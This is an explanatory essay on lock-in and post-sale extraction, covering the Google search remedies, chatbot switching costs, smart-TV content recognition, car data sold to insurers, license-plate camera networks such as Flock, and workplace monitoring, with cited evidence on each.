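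So habit, inattention and low expectations of Bing seem to matter more than the effort of switching. The researchers estimated that removing all these obstacles would raise Bing's market share by 15 percentage points but be worth only about $6 a year to each user. If that is right, the average searcher loses little from Google's best-known form of lock-in, at least with Bing as it is now. The estimate doesn't account for any better search engine that might have existed if Google had not paid to be the default.

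### What the court ordered

Mehta rejected the government's most drastic requests. Google does not have to sell its Chrome browser or show users a screen for choosing a search engine, and it may keep paying to be the default. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) explains that he refused to ban the payments because he expected a ban to harm the companies that receive them.

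The final judgment, which runs for six years, instead limits each default agreement to one year. Google wanted longer agreements that its partners could leave annually, but Mehta found that partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, rivals know when to bid. Google also can't make a payment for one device or browser setting depend on getting another.

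Google must also share some of its search data with approved competitors and supply them with search results and ads. Its exclusive deals had brought it far more searches than its rivals received, and data from those searches improved its results, which attracted more users. Access to the data is meant to give competitors some of that advantage.

The contract limits took effect on February 3, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The report, from May, gives late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 as the earliest expected time for competitors to start receiving data and search results. Google has objected that some of the enforcers' plans go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

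Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, 2026). The states want Google banned from paying to be the default, because they say it will otherwise be free to buy "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

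Critics of Google find these remedies too mild. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found Google had broken the law and then let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons". One of the judges, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to make Google sell its advertising-technology businesses. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

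### Making it cheaper to leave

The Google judgment mostly helps rival companies, while Doctorow's preferred remedies would make it easier for users to leave a platform. One is portability, which lets people take their data or purchases with them. For example, his proposed "right to exit" would let Kindle owners move their e-books to another company's device.

Portability would not help much on a social network, because people who leave can take their photos with them but can no longer message their friends there. Interoperability would let them leave and still exchange messages with the people who stayed. The European Union already requires this of WhatsApp, and in November 2025 its owner, Meta, announced the first two outside apps that would connect to it, BirdyChat and Haiket. Both are tiny, so it is too early to tell whether the rule will lead many people to leave WhatsApp.

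The earlier example shows what such rules could be worth:

| Competition for new users | Cost of leaving | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $40 | $60 | $140 | $200 |
| Weak | $40 | $100 | $140 | $240 |
| Strong | $10 | $90 | $110 | $200 |
| Weak | $10 | $100 | $110 | $210 |

Making it cheaper to leave saves users $30 if competition for new users is weak, but if competition is strong, it changes only when they pay, not how much. The economist Brian Viard found in a 2007 study that AT&T and MCI cut their prices after American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies, which suggests that such savings can occur in practice.

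Doctorow also wants to make it legal to build software that works with a company's product even if that company objects. DoorDash's app hid the size of a tip until a driver accepted the delivery, so a company called Para wrote software that showed drivers the tip before they accepted. DoorDash blocked Para's software. Doctorow blames the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that restricts breaking digital locks, because under it even studying how such an app works can be a crime.

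Opening up a service to reduce lock-in can put its users at risk by spreading their personal data to more companies, which critics of surveillance have good reason to dislike. Google warned Mehta that a company might qualify for its search data and then misuse it. He agreed that this was a real danger and required competitors to prove every year that they still qualify.

### Does the theory explain too much?

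A three-stage theory can fit almost any disappointing product. If the service is still good, it is in the first stage, and if it gets worse, it has moved on. Doctorow's stricter definition can be tested, because it predicts that owners will restrict people's choices before quality falls and that services that are easy to leave will hold up better. Google's payments for defaults did come before the alleged decline, but nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a broad sample of services, including ones that improved.

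The causes he gives also don't fit the timing well. The change in US antitrust policy that he blames dates from the Reagan administration, and the copyright law dates from 1998, the year Google was founded. Google was excellent for many years under both. Employees' loss of bargaining power can't explain a decision made in 2019 either, if that loss came with the layoffs that started in 2023. The end of easy growth fits the date much better, and it is similar to Tim O'Reilly's explanation that investors punish companies whose growth slows.

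NPR found most of Doctorow's explanation "hardly novel" because it comes down to too little competition and too little regulation. The explanation could still be right even if it isn't new. Amazon rejects the theory. Its spokesperson told NPR that the value it offers customers "has only gotten better and better over time" and disputed his figures for its fees. A service can improve by delivering faster while its search results get worse, so neither side's examples settle whether the service as a whole got better or worse.

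Others argue that people who stay on a service must still like it. In a podcast from ECGI, a research institute for corporate governance, Doctorow answers that people stay because leaving is hard and competitors have disappeared. Both can be true of the same person, who may prefer Facebook to quitting but would prefer a rival where they could still reach their friends.

### How locked in are chatbot users?

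Doctorow expects AI companies to behave the same way once customers have built chatbots into their lives and businesses. They could raise prices, add ads, or send questions to cheaper models that give worse answers. Customers would have trouble noticing a switch to a cheaper model, because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. If a chatbot recommends an inferior product that earns the company a commission, the customer can't easily tell whether the company arranged this or the model made a mistake. Doctorow is describing incentives and offers no data on how often any of this happens. He also thinks AI companies' losses may bankrupt them first.

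An individual who switches chatbots mainly stands to lose what the old one has stored about them, such as their projects and preferences. Much of this is easy to move, since the user can ask the chatbot to write it down and paste the result into a rival. Suppose rebuilding the rest takes two hours, and the user values each hour at $20. The company could then raise the price of a $20 monthly plan by at most $40 a year, or about 17%, before the user would do better to leave.

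A business can have much more to lose by switching. It may have connected a chatbot to its files, customer records and approval rules, and would have to rebuild and test each connection. If this costs $50,000 and the business spends $100,000 a year on the service, its supplier could raise the price by half before the savings from switching would cover that cost within a year.

Many people and businesses use several AI tools, which makes them harder to lock in. Someone with a second chatbot open in another tab can move a task there with almost no effort. A business can switch just as easily if it uses software that sends requests to several companies' models and has tested more than one of them on the same work. But using several tools helps only if they can replace one another. A law firm that uses one chatbot for research and another for billing may find it just as hard to give up either.

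For now, lock-in looks weak for most individuals and potentially serious for businesses with deep integrations. It could also develop through the devices on which people first use a chatbot. In its search antitrust case, Google asked to keep the right to require phone makers to carry its AI products exclusively as a condition of licensing Maps and YouTube. Judge Mehta refused because he did not want Google to repeat with its chatbot, Gemini, what it had done with search.

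## Connected devices that keep collecting and charging after sale

A chatbot user can switch to a competitor by opening another tab, but someone who has paid $600 for a television or $40,000 for a car will probably keep it for years. As long as the device stays online, its maker can keep earning money from it. The maker can sell records of how people use the device, show ads on its screen, charge a subscription for features already built in, or control who supplies its parts and repairs. It can also change what the buyer paid for, because a software update can add an ad or remove a setting.

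The ads can spread to other devices. Techdirt's Karl Bode cites a report that some LG computer monitors had been installing an app on connected computers since at least 2024, under the guise of driver updates. Some owners then saw pop-up ads for McAfee security software.

### How a television recognizes a program

Most smart TVs have automatic content recognition (ACR), software that identifies what is on the screen. It resembles Shazam, the app that names a song after hearing a few seconds of it. Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues (2027), in *Watching the Watchers*, a Northeastern University study accepted for a conference next year, describe four steps:

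1. The TV takes short samples of the picture or sound.
2. It sends the samples, or fingerprints made from them, to a recognition company.
3. The company compares them with a library of known content to find out what the household is watching.
4. The TV maker or its partners use the viewing history to target ads, or sell it to other companies.

A fingerprint is a short code computed from the picture or sound. The recognition company has computed fingerprints from its own copy of a film, so it can identify the film when a TV sends matching ones. If the TV sends only fingerprints and not images, the company should be unable to identify a private document on the screen, because it should match nothing in the company's library. But a long list of the programs a household watches can still reveal a lot about its politics, religion or health.

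For *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024), Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues recorded the internet traffic of Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. According to LG's documentation, its software captures a frame every 10 milliseconds. The researchers saw traffic only every 15 seconds, so the TV probably sends fingerprints of those frames in batches. Samsung's software captures two frames a second, and its TV sent data about once a minute. The messages were encrypted, so the researchers inferred their purpose from their timing, volume and destination.

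In Britain, the LG television exchanged about 4.8 megabytes with its automatic content recognition (ACR) server during an hour of antenna viewing. It exchanged 4.3 megabytes when displaying a laptop or game console, but less than 0.3 megabytes in the Netflix and YouTube apps. Using a smart TV only as a screen for another device therefore does not prevent tracking. The researchers suggest that copyright may protect the streaming apps, or that companies such as Netflix want sole control over their viewing figures. If the second explanation is right, tracking was limited to suit companies such as Netflix, while owners who wanted to avoid it had to find a setting in a menu.

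The makers' own free streaming channels produced heavy ACR traffic in the United States but not in Britain, perhaps because agreements with program suppliers differ between the two countries.

### Does opting out work?

Anselmi and colleagues found that all traffic to the automatic content recognition (ACR) servers stopped once they opted out. In 2026, Côté reached a similar result on Samsung, Sony and LG televisions in *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, written for the product-testing site RTINGS. On the other TVs, Côté could not separate ACR data from other traffic, so the tests could not show whether opting out worked.

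Mammadov and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Watching the Watchers*, with 5,943 automated experiments on 12 televisions. It covers the eight operating systems that run about 95% of American smart TVs. Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets still sent traffic consistent with ACR after the researchers opted out, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. The traffic was encrypted, so nobody has confirmed what it contained.

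The results for Samsung conflict, possibly because the methods differed. Anselmi and colleagues looked for server addresses containing "acr", and Côté looked for known or clearly identifiable ACR services. Mammadov and colleagues controlled what was on the screen and looked for servers whose traffic changed in response, which can reveal an ACR server even if its name doesn't indicate its purpose. But the studies also used different models and software, and a server's traffic might change with the program for reasons other than ACR. Opting out probably reduces the tracking, but an owner can't be sure that the tracking stops.

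Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL in December 2025, accusing them of collecting viewing data without proper consent. On January 5, 2026, a court temporarily barred Samsung from collecting Texans' data, but it vacated the order the next day, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit* (2026). Paxton's office announced the order as a "major victory" the day it was vacated, in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026).

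Samsung settled in February and agreed to show clear consent screens and to collect ACR data only from people who had given informed consent (Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026)). The company maintains that its earlier notices followed Texas law and that its TVs "do not spy on consumers" (FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*). LG settled in May (National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026)). Because both companies settled, neither case produced a final ruling on whether the old consent screens were legal.

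Private plaintiffs have had less success. In November 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims against Sony but let two others proceed (Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*). In Portugal, a consumer group has asked the courts to examine LG's televisions, although LG denies the report behind the request (TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*).

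The default settings may be changing. When Anselmi and colleagues set up their TVs in 2024, they described opting in to ACR as the default. By November 2026, Samsung, LG and Amazon had told The Verge that ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same about its American devices. But Côté had found two ACR-related settings on by default on an Amazon television that summer. Amazon may have changed them since, or it may not count them as ACR.

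### How driving data reached insurers

Driving data can affect what a household pays for insurance, while viewing data mostly affects which ads it sees. General Motors connects its cars to the internet through OnStar, which had a feature called Smart Driver that rated people's driving. In January 2025 the FTC accused GM of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without properly telling drivers or getting their consent. The agency said GM had recorded some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds.

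The complaint said GM had told drivers the data was for their "own assessment of their driving habits", according to WSB-TV. GM sold it to companies including LexisNexis and Verisk (TechCrunch's *The FTC's data-sharing order against GM is finally settled*). Both compile information about individuals for insurers, who then raised drivers' rates, according to Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal*. Many drivers had not understood that they were enrolled (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finalizes GM OnStar order over geolocation data practices*).

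In March 2024 The New York Times described a Chevrolet Bolt driver near Seattle whose insurance had gone up by 21%. He asked LexisNexis for his file and found a record of 640 trips he and his wife had taken over six months, including each instance of hard braking and sharp acceleration.

Insurers can reasonably say that better data lets them charge careful drivers less, so one driver's higher premium may pay for another's discount. But braking hard to avoid a child looks the same in the data as braking hard after following too closely. Drivers who don't know about the file also cannot correct it or change how they drive.

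GM ended Smart Driver in 2024 and settled with the FTC. The final order, from January 2026, bans GM for five years from giving drivers' location and behavior data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on consumers. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies. Also for 20 years, it must let drivers obtain their data, request its deletion and opt out of the collection of location and driving data. The FTC imposed no fine. After the ban ends in 2031, GM could sell driving data to these agencies again if its customers agreed.

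### Paying for heat, ink, repairs and privacy

In July 2022 BMW drew wide criticism for selling heated seats by subscription in South Korea and several other countries. The cars already had the heating elements, and owners paid about $18 a month, or about $415 once, for BMW to switch them on. BMW argued that this let people try a feature, or add one that the car's first owner had not wanted.

The subscription can be cheaper. A driver who wants heated seats for three months a year and keeps the car for four years pays $216. Putting the same seats in every car can also cost less than building two versions, so buyers who never used the heaters did not necessarily pay more for them. Many people still felt BMW was charging them twice, and it dropped the seat subscription in 2023. Such a subscription is hard to call extraction if buyers know about it in advance, because they can compare the full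 cost with that of another car.

Printer owners have had less warning. In September 2016, some HP OfficeJet printers began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges because of software HP had delivered in an update. HP said it was protecting print quality and its intellectual property. In January 2024, its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told CNBC that HP regards each printer it sells as an investment, and a bad one if the customer doesn't use HP's supplies. This business model is old and openly practiced, but blocking cartridges that used to work changes the terms for people who have already bought the printer.

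Repairs on a modern tractor often require software as well as tools. In January 2025 the FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued the tractor maker Deere & Company, alleging that only its authorized dealers could get its complete repair software, so farmers had to pay those dealers' prices and wait for a visit, which can be very costly during a harvest. Deere denies breaking the law and says it supports customers who do their own repairs. In July 2025 it began selling a more capable repair tool for $195 per machine per year. The tool may reduce delays, but Deere also earns subscription fees from people who repair their own tractors.

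On March 28, 2025, Amazon removed a privacy setting from some Echo smart speakers that people had already bought. The setting let the speaker turn spoken requests into text on the device, so that owners did not have to send Amazon recordings of their voices. After removing it, Amazon began processing all requests on its own servers. It said that new AI features needed more computing power than a speaker has, and that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting. Owners could still have Amazon delete the recordings after processing them, but then the speaker could no longer tell family members apart by voice.

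Few people used that setting, but they were probably the customers who cared most about privacy. Anyone who had bought an Echo because of the setting now had to accept the change or stop using the speaker.

### Does the later income lower the purchase price?

Device makers respond that income after the sale lets them charge less upfront and pays for years of software updates. The arithmetic in the previous section supports the first claim if competition is strong. A television that costs $400 to make and sell, and brings in $100 of profit from ads and data, can sell for $300 without a loss.

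Vizio's accounts fit this pattern. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (Wood, 2026) reports that the company sold televisions for less than they cost to produce but made a gross profit on advertising and services. In 2023 Vizio took in almost $600 million from advertising and services, but its net profit was about $28 million. Most of the money therefore went toward the losses on televisions and the cost of running the company. Some of it paid for the ad business itself, so not all of it helped buyers.

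Walmart bought Vizio for $2.3 billion in 2024, or roughly $128 for each of the 18 million households then using Vizio's software. Walmart can connect the ads a household sees to its later purchases in Walmart stores, so the viewing data may be worth more to Walmart than it was to Vizio. People who had already bought a Vizio television got no share of any such gain.

In a lawsuit filed on November 25, 2026, Nebraska's attorney general alleges that TCL's income from viewing data lets it undercut its competitors (KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026)). This allegation supports the makers' argument about prices, perhaps unintentionally. He also says that most Nebraskans would not have bought a TCL television had they known how it worked.

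Both statements can be true. If tracking makes a television $50 cheaper, a buyer who would pay at most $10 to avoid tracking gains $40, and one who would pay up to $80 loses $30. Buyers who don't know about the tracking can't tell whether they gained or lost.

A fairer test compares the same product with and without the later income. Amazon has long sold Kindle e-readers for $20 less if the buyer accepts ads on the lock screen. Buyers can see this discount and turn it down. The example shows that a company can sell both versions side by side, though it doesn't prove that every Kindle would cost $20 more without the ads, since Amazon sets both prices. Television makers rarely offer such a choice.

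Cheaper screens, not tracking, are the main reason for the long fall in television prices. American price statistics, which adjust for quality, show steep declines for years before 2012, when Samsung began adding ACR to its sets.

The evidence on ink supports the makers' argument less well. In its 2024 financial year, HP's operating margin was about 19% in printing and about 6% in computers. If competition forced HP to return all its ink profits to customers through cheaper printers, the two margins should be closer. The comparison is only suggestive, because HP's patents and brand may explain some of the gap and personal computers are an unusually competitive business.

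The argument that data sales subsidize the product barely applies to cars. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported in 2024 that Verisk had paid Hyundai about $1 million for data from 1.7 million cars, or 61 cents per car, and had paid Honda 26 cents per car. Even if Hyundai had passed on the full 61 cents, nobody would have noticed it in the price of a car. A 21% increase like the Bolt driver's would add $315 a year to a $1,500 premium. Most of that money would go to the insurer, so the carmaker can expose its customer to a large loss while gaining almost nothing itself.

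Updates cost money, and a television that runs apps needs them for years, but ads on the home screen could pay for them without a record of everything the household watches. The argument that tracking is needed to fund updates is weakest for someone who uses the TV only as a laptop screen. That person needs few updates, yet in the British tests the LG set sent almost as much ACR data when used this way as it did during antenna viewing.

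### When consent is real

A buyer has really agreed to data collection or charges after the sale if they knew about them before paying and could refuse them without losing functions they had paid for. Smart TVs often fail the first condition because the relevant screens appear during setup, after the buyer has taken the television home.

Even then, the screens can be hard to understand. Côté found that TCL calls its ACR setting "Interactive Service", Sony calls it "Samba Interactive TV" and Samsung calls it "Viewing Information Services". On one model, Hisense presented ACR as a way to improve the picture, without clearly explaining whether the data would also serve advertisers. On a Roku television, ACR was first mentioned in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the remote control's microphone, and users had to tick "I understand" to finish setting up the remote.

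Vizio was more direct, but buyers lost more by refusing. Those who declined to share viewing data lost all the apps and could use only the HDMI and coaxial inputs. Those who agreed and later changed their minds had to reset the television. Netflix kept working on Côté's Samsung set with ACR turned off, so making apps depend on data sharing is a business decision. Sony and TCL also offered a "basic TV" mode without the smart features.

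Owners can keep a television offline and plug in a streaming device instead, but the device's maker may then see much of what they watch. Disconnecting the TV temporarily may not help either. Nebraska alleges that TCL's sets store viewing data while offline and send it as soon as they reconnect.

Consent to later changes is even harder to obtain, because the owner has already paid for the device. An owner who dislikes a new ad or the removal of a setting can refuse only by giving up part of the product or buying another one. A maker could avoid this by keeping the old version working for existing owners or offering a refund. If it promised either before the sale, buyers could compare devices on that basis.

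Some car insurers collect driving data on clearer terms. A driver installs an app or a small device in the car, lets the insurer monitor trips, and may get a discount. In some states the premium can also go up. But the driver knows that the data will affect the premium, and the car works just as well for people who decline.

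## Surveillance tools sold to police and employers

When police or employers buy surveillance tools, the people being watched have no say as buyers. A driver who dislikes an insurer's tracking app can give up the discount, but nobody can opt out of a police camera on the road to work, and an employee often cannot refuse monitoring software without changing jobs. The people being watched may still pay for the tools as taxpayers. In Texas, a state agency secretly took $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for license-plate cameras, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.

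Consumer surplus does not measure whether the people being watched are better off, just as it does not for a job applicant rejected by a program. They could be better off, for example if car thefts fall, so the relevant evidence is about crime, wrongful stops and stress at work.

### When software does the listening

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying in *AI and Spying*. A detective doing surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while a detective who is spying bugs the house and reports the conversations. Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying stayed expensive because someone had to listen to the recordings. Schneier argues that AI removes this limit because software can summarize an hour-long meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic.

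Software could make reviewing recorded conversations far cheaper. If an analyst costs $30 an hour and software can read the transcript of an hour's conversation for one cent, reviewing a million hours of conversation would cost $30 million with analysts and $10,000 with software. Whoever kept the recordings could also search them later, for example to find people who had talked about attending a protest, without having suspected anyone beforehand.

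Schneier expects companies, not just governments, to do this. He thinks Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to target ads because advertisers learned too little from keywords, and that advertisers will demand such data once software can understand conversations. Laws or customers could still prevent companies from providing it.

Cheap analysis can also make many mistakes when it is applied to millions of people. Suppose software scans the conversations of 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning a crime, and correctly classifies 99% of both the plotters and the innocent. It finds 99 of the plotters but also flags about 100,000 innocent people. An agency must either pay investigators to check everyone flagged or act on a list of people who are almost all innocent.

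Police already use AI to search camera records. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Ars Technica that Border Patrol uses AI to look for "suspicious" driving patterns and then stops the drivers (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026).

### How a license-plate network works

The best-known seller of plate readers in the United States is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*. Flock's cameras photograph every car that passes, unlike speed cameras, which photograph only drivers who break the limit. Software reads the plate and compares it with a "hot list" of stolen cars and other vehicles that police want to find. The system alerts officers if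 the plate is on the list, and it keeps a record of when and where the car passed even if the plate isn't.

An officer can later search the cameras' records by license plate or keyword. Agencies can also open their records to one another, so a town that buys ten cameras may be able to search records from thousands. Each new customer makes the network more useful to the others by adding records, largely of its own residents' movements.

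Police in San Jose, California, searched the city's database about 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025, without needing a warrant, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed*.

### Do plate readers reduce crime?

CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026) reports that plate readers have helped police catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers. These cases don't show how often the cameras help.

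Two randomized experiments, both more than a decade old, tested license plate readers mounted on patrol cars. One found no effect on car theft. In the other, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), police made more arrests and recovered more stolen cars, but thefts did not fall.

The best evidence on fixed cameras is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both criminologists and former police officers, which they describe in City Journal. They compared 216 agencies that had switched on their first camera with about 1,800 others serving populations of similar size. In the following year, car thefts fell about 11% relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that the cameras contributed to the drop in car thefts.

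The number of car thefts that police cleared by arrest rose by about 16%, but the increase began before the cameras were turned on. Departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, so the cameras probably didn't cause all of the increase. American police cleared only 8.2% of car thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16% increase would raise that to about 9.5%.

The agencies chose when to install cameras, and some may have done so after an unusual surge in thefts that would have faded anyway. The largest declines came in the places with the most car theft, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). That could mean the cameras help most where theft is most common, or that thefts were returning to normal. Flock supplied the installation records but says it neither paid for the study nor influenced it.

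Flock makes a far bigger claim in its own research, that its products help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. Its employees based this estimate on a customer survey and a statistical analysis. One of the two academics who oversaw the work later said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. The 11% figure, which is for preventing one kind of crime, is more credible.

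Critics can also misuse figures. Atlanta police cleared 9.9% of car thefts in 2021 but only 3.9% in 2024, despite the area's thousands of cameras. Over the same period, however, thieves had learned to exploit a weakness in Kia cars. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* reports that the rate was back to 10.2% in 2025.

### Stalking and false alarms

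The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents of misuse or error involving automated license plate readers. The institute, a law firm, is suing San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, over their cameras. In one case, prosecutors accuse an Indiana sheriff's deputy of making more than 6,000 illegal searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew. In another, a Texas deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman at the request of her abusive partner, after she had allegedly had an abortion.

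Police misused databases long before Flock. Mourtgos and Adams cite a 2016 Associated Press count of more than 325 officers and other employees who lost their jobs or were suspended for such misuse over three years. A license plate reader network can give a stalker more than the address on a driver's license record, because it can show where the victim goes each day.

The few hundred known incidents are few compared with San Jose's 15,000 searches a day, but nobody knows how many go undetected. Officers usually have to enter a reason for a search, but in Norfolk three vague entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. An auditor can't tell from such entries whether an officer was investigating a murder or tracking his wife out of jealousy.

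Plate readers can also harm people when everyone follows the rules. A camera may misread a plate, or the hot list may still include a stolen car that its owner has recovered. An audit in Los Angeles found that police investigated 161 owners in two months because Flock had mistakenly flagged their cars as stolen. In a typical period in Oak Park, Illinois, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Some of these stops are dangerous. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* recounts how officers held Brian Hofer at gunpoint in 2018 after a plate reader wrongly flagged his car. Hofer now runs Secure Justice, a group that tracks which cities drop Flock.

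### Who controls the cameras

People who object to the cameras cannot cancel a contract themselves, but they can pressure the officials who signed it. Secure Justice counted 90 cities and counties that ended their Flock contracts in August 2026 alone. Flock said new customers still outnumbered departing ones by about ten to one, but in early December it announced it was cutting 28% of its staff. Growth had been slower than expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The founders told employees in a message that they hear thanks from a crime victim every day (Gibbs, 2026, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*).

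Flock's cameras can keep recording after a city ends its contract. Officials in Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, covered theirs with trash bags, according to 404 Media. The city of Plymouth canceled its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged a journalist who lives there. A month later, Flock had not said when it would remove the equipment, so the police chief unplugged it (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*).

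Los Angeles police decided not to renew their contract with Flock, saying its terms gave the company ownership of the records. Flock says its customers own them, according to Fortune (2026). Who can search the records may matter more than who owns them. According to Washington Senate Democrats (2026), at least eight police agencies in Washington State appeared to have shared license plate data with Border Patrol, which could also see data from at least ten others without a formal agreement.

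In August, Flock announced that it would cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and require a case number for every search. By January 1, police customers must also use software that locks out officers whose searches look abnormal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agencies can still keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. Officers can also easily invent a case number if no one checks it, and the person in charge of checking may be the one breaking the rules. A police chief in Georgia, for example, allegedly stalked an ex-girlfriend. Mourtgos and Adams therefore want mandatory audits by outsiders, like those the FBI conducts for its own databases.

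State rules on license plate readers vary widely. Washington's law, in force since March 2026, restricts the readers to certain investigations, bans their use for immigration enforcement and generally limits data storage to 21 days (American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act*). During the debate, a police chief objected to much shorter storage limits because "investigations don't work on a three-day timeline" (Axios' *Washington eyes limits on license plate data* (2026)). Florida has banned the cameras from state highways, and Texas has stopped state agencies from paying for Flock's cameras. California's legislature has failed five times to regulate the cameras, most recently in September (CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026)).

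### Doorbells and faces

Police can also get video from residents' own cameras. Amazon's Ring doorbells record visitors and often part of the street, so the owner's consent doesn't cover everyone in the picture. In 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that it had given police footage 11 times that year without the owner's permission, citing emergencies. In 2024 Ring shut down a tool that let police ask residents for video through its app, but brought back a version the following year. It planned to connect that version to Flock, but dropped the plan in February 2026 after a backlash to a Super Bowl ad about using doorbells to find lost dogs.

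Ring once credited its doorbells with cutting burglaries by 55% in a Los Angeles neighborhood. MIT Technology Review examined this claim in 2018 and could not reproduce it from public crime data.

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces. It copied billions of photos from social networks and other websites, and its software converts each face into a set of numbers that it can compare with a picture of a suspect. A Florida man charged with vehicular homicide was cleared after his lawyers used Clearview to find a witness. In Georgia, police jailed a man for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, because Clearview had returned his photo as a match.

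Clearview has lost or settled several legal cases, but it is still in business. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), it agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, or to police in Illinois for five years. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave people in the photos a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at the time. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no offices in the European Union and disputes the regulators' authority over it.

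### Data the state could not collect itself

Critics argue that these companies let governments obtain data they could not lawfully gather themselves. The clearest example is phone location data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have nevertheless bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never passed it.

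The argument is weaker for license plates, which anyone on the street can read. *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data* (Schwartz and Cao, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replies that the cameras build a searchable record of where nearly everyone drives, which no officer could compile by hand. A federal judge has ruled for Norfolk in a lawsuit over its cameras, and the residents who sued plan to appeal.

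The critics have a stronger case when sharing breaks a specific law. Illinois, for example, forbids giving license plate data to immigration authorities, but a state audit in 2025 found that they were getting Flock data. A pooled network can bypass a limit that elected representatives set, even if the local police never intended it.

### Monitoring at work

Monitoring software can record an employee's keystrokes, mouse movements, web browsing and messages, and take regular screenshots. Some products combine these into a productivity score. Warehouse scanners time each task, and cameras and sensors in trucks record speed and hard braking. Some companies also use behavioral data to set pay.

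Employers say they need monitoring to prevent fraud, protect confidential data and keep workers safe. But monitoring software can record activity more easily than useful work. In 2022 The New York Times described social workers whose software marked them idle while they counseled patients away from their keyboards. Employees can also fake activity. Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people in 2024 after accusing them of simulating keyboard use.

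A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found essentially no relationship between electronic monitoring and performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed, but monitoring accounted for only about 1% of the differences in stress (a correlation of 0.11). These are averages, so the effect could be severe in a few workplaces.

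Monitoring aimed at a specific problem can work much better. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by servers. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior, not because dishonest workers left. The servers probably also earned more in tips. By contrast, when Ethan Bernstein put curtains around production lines at a Chinese phone factory, output rose by 10% to 15% because workers could use faster methods they had been hiding from their managers.

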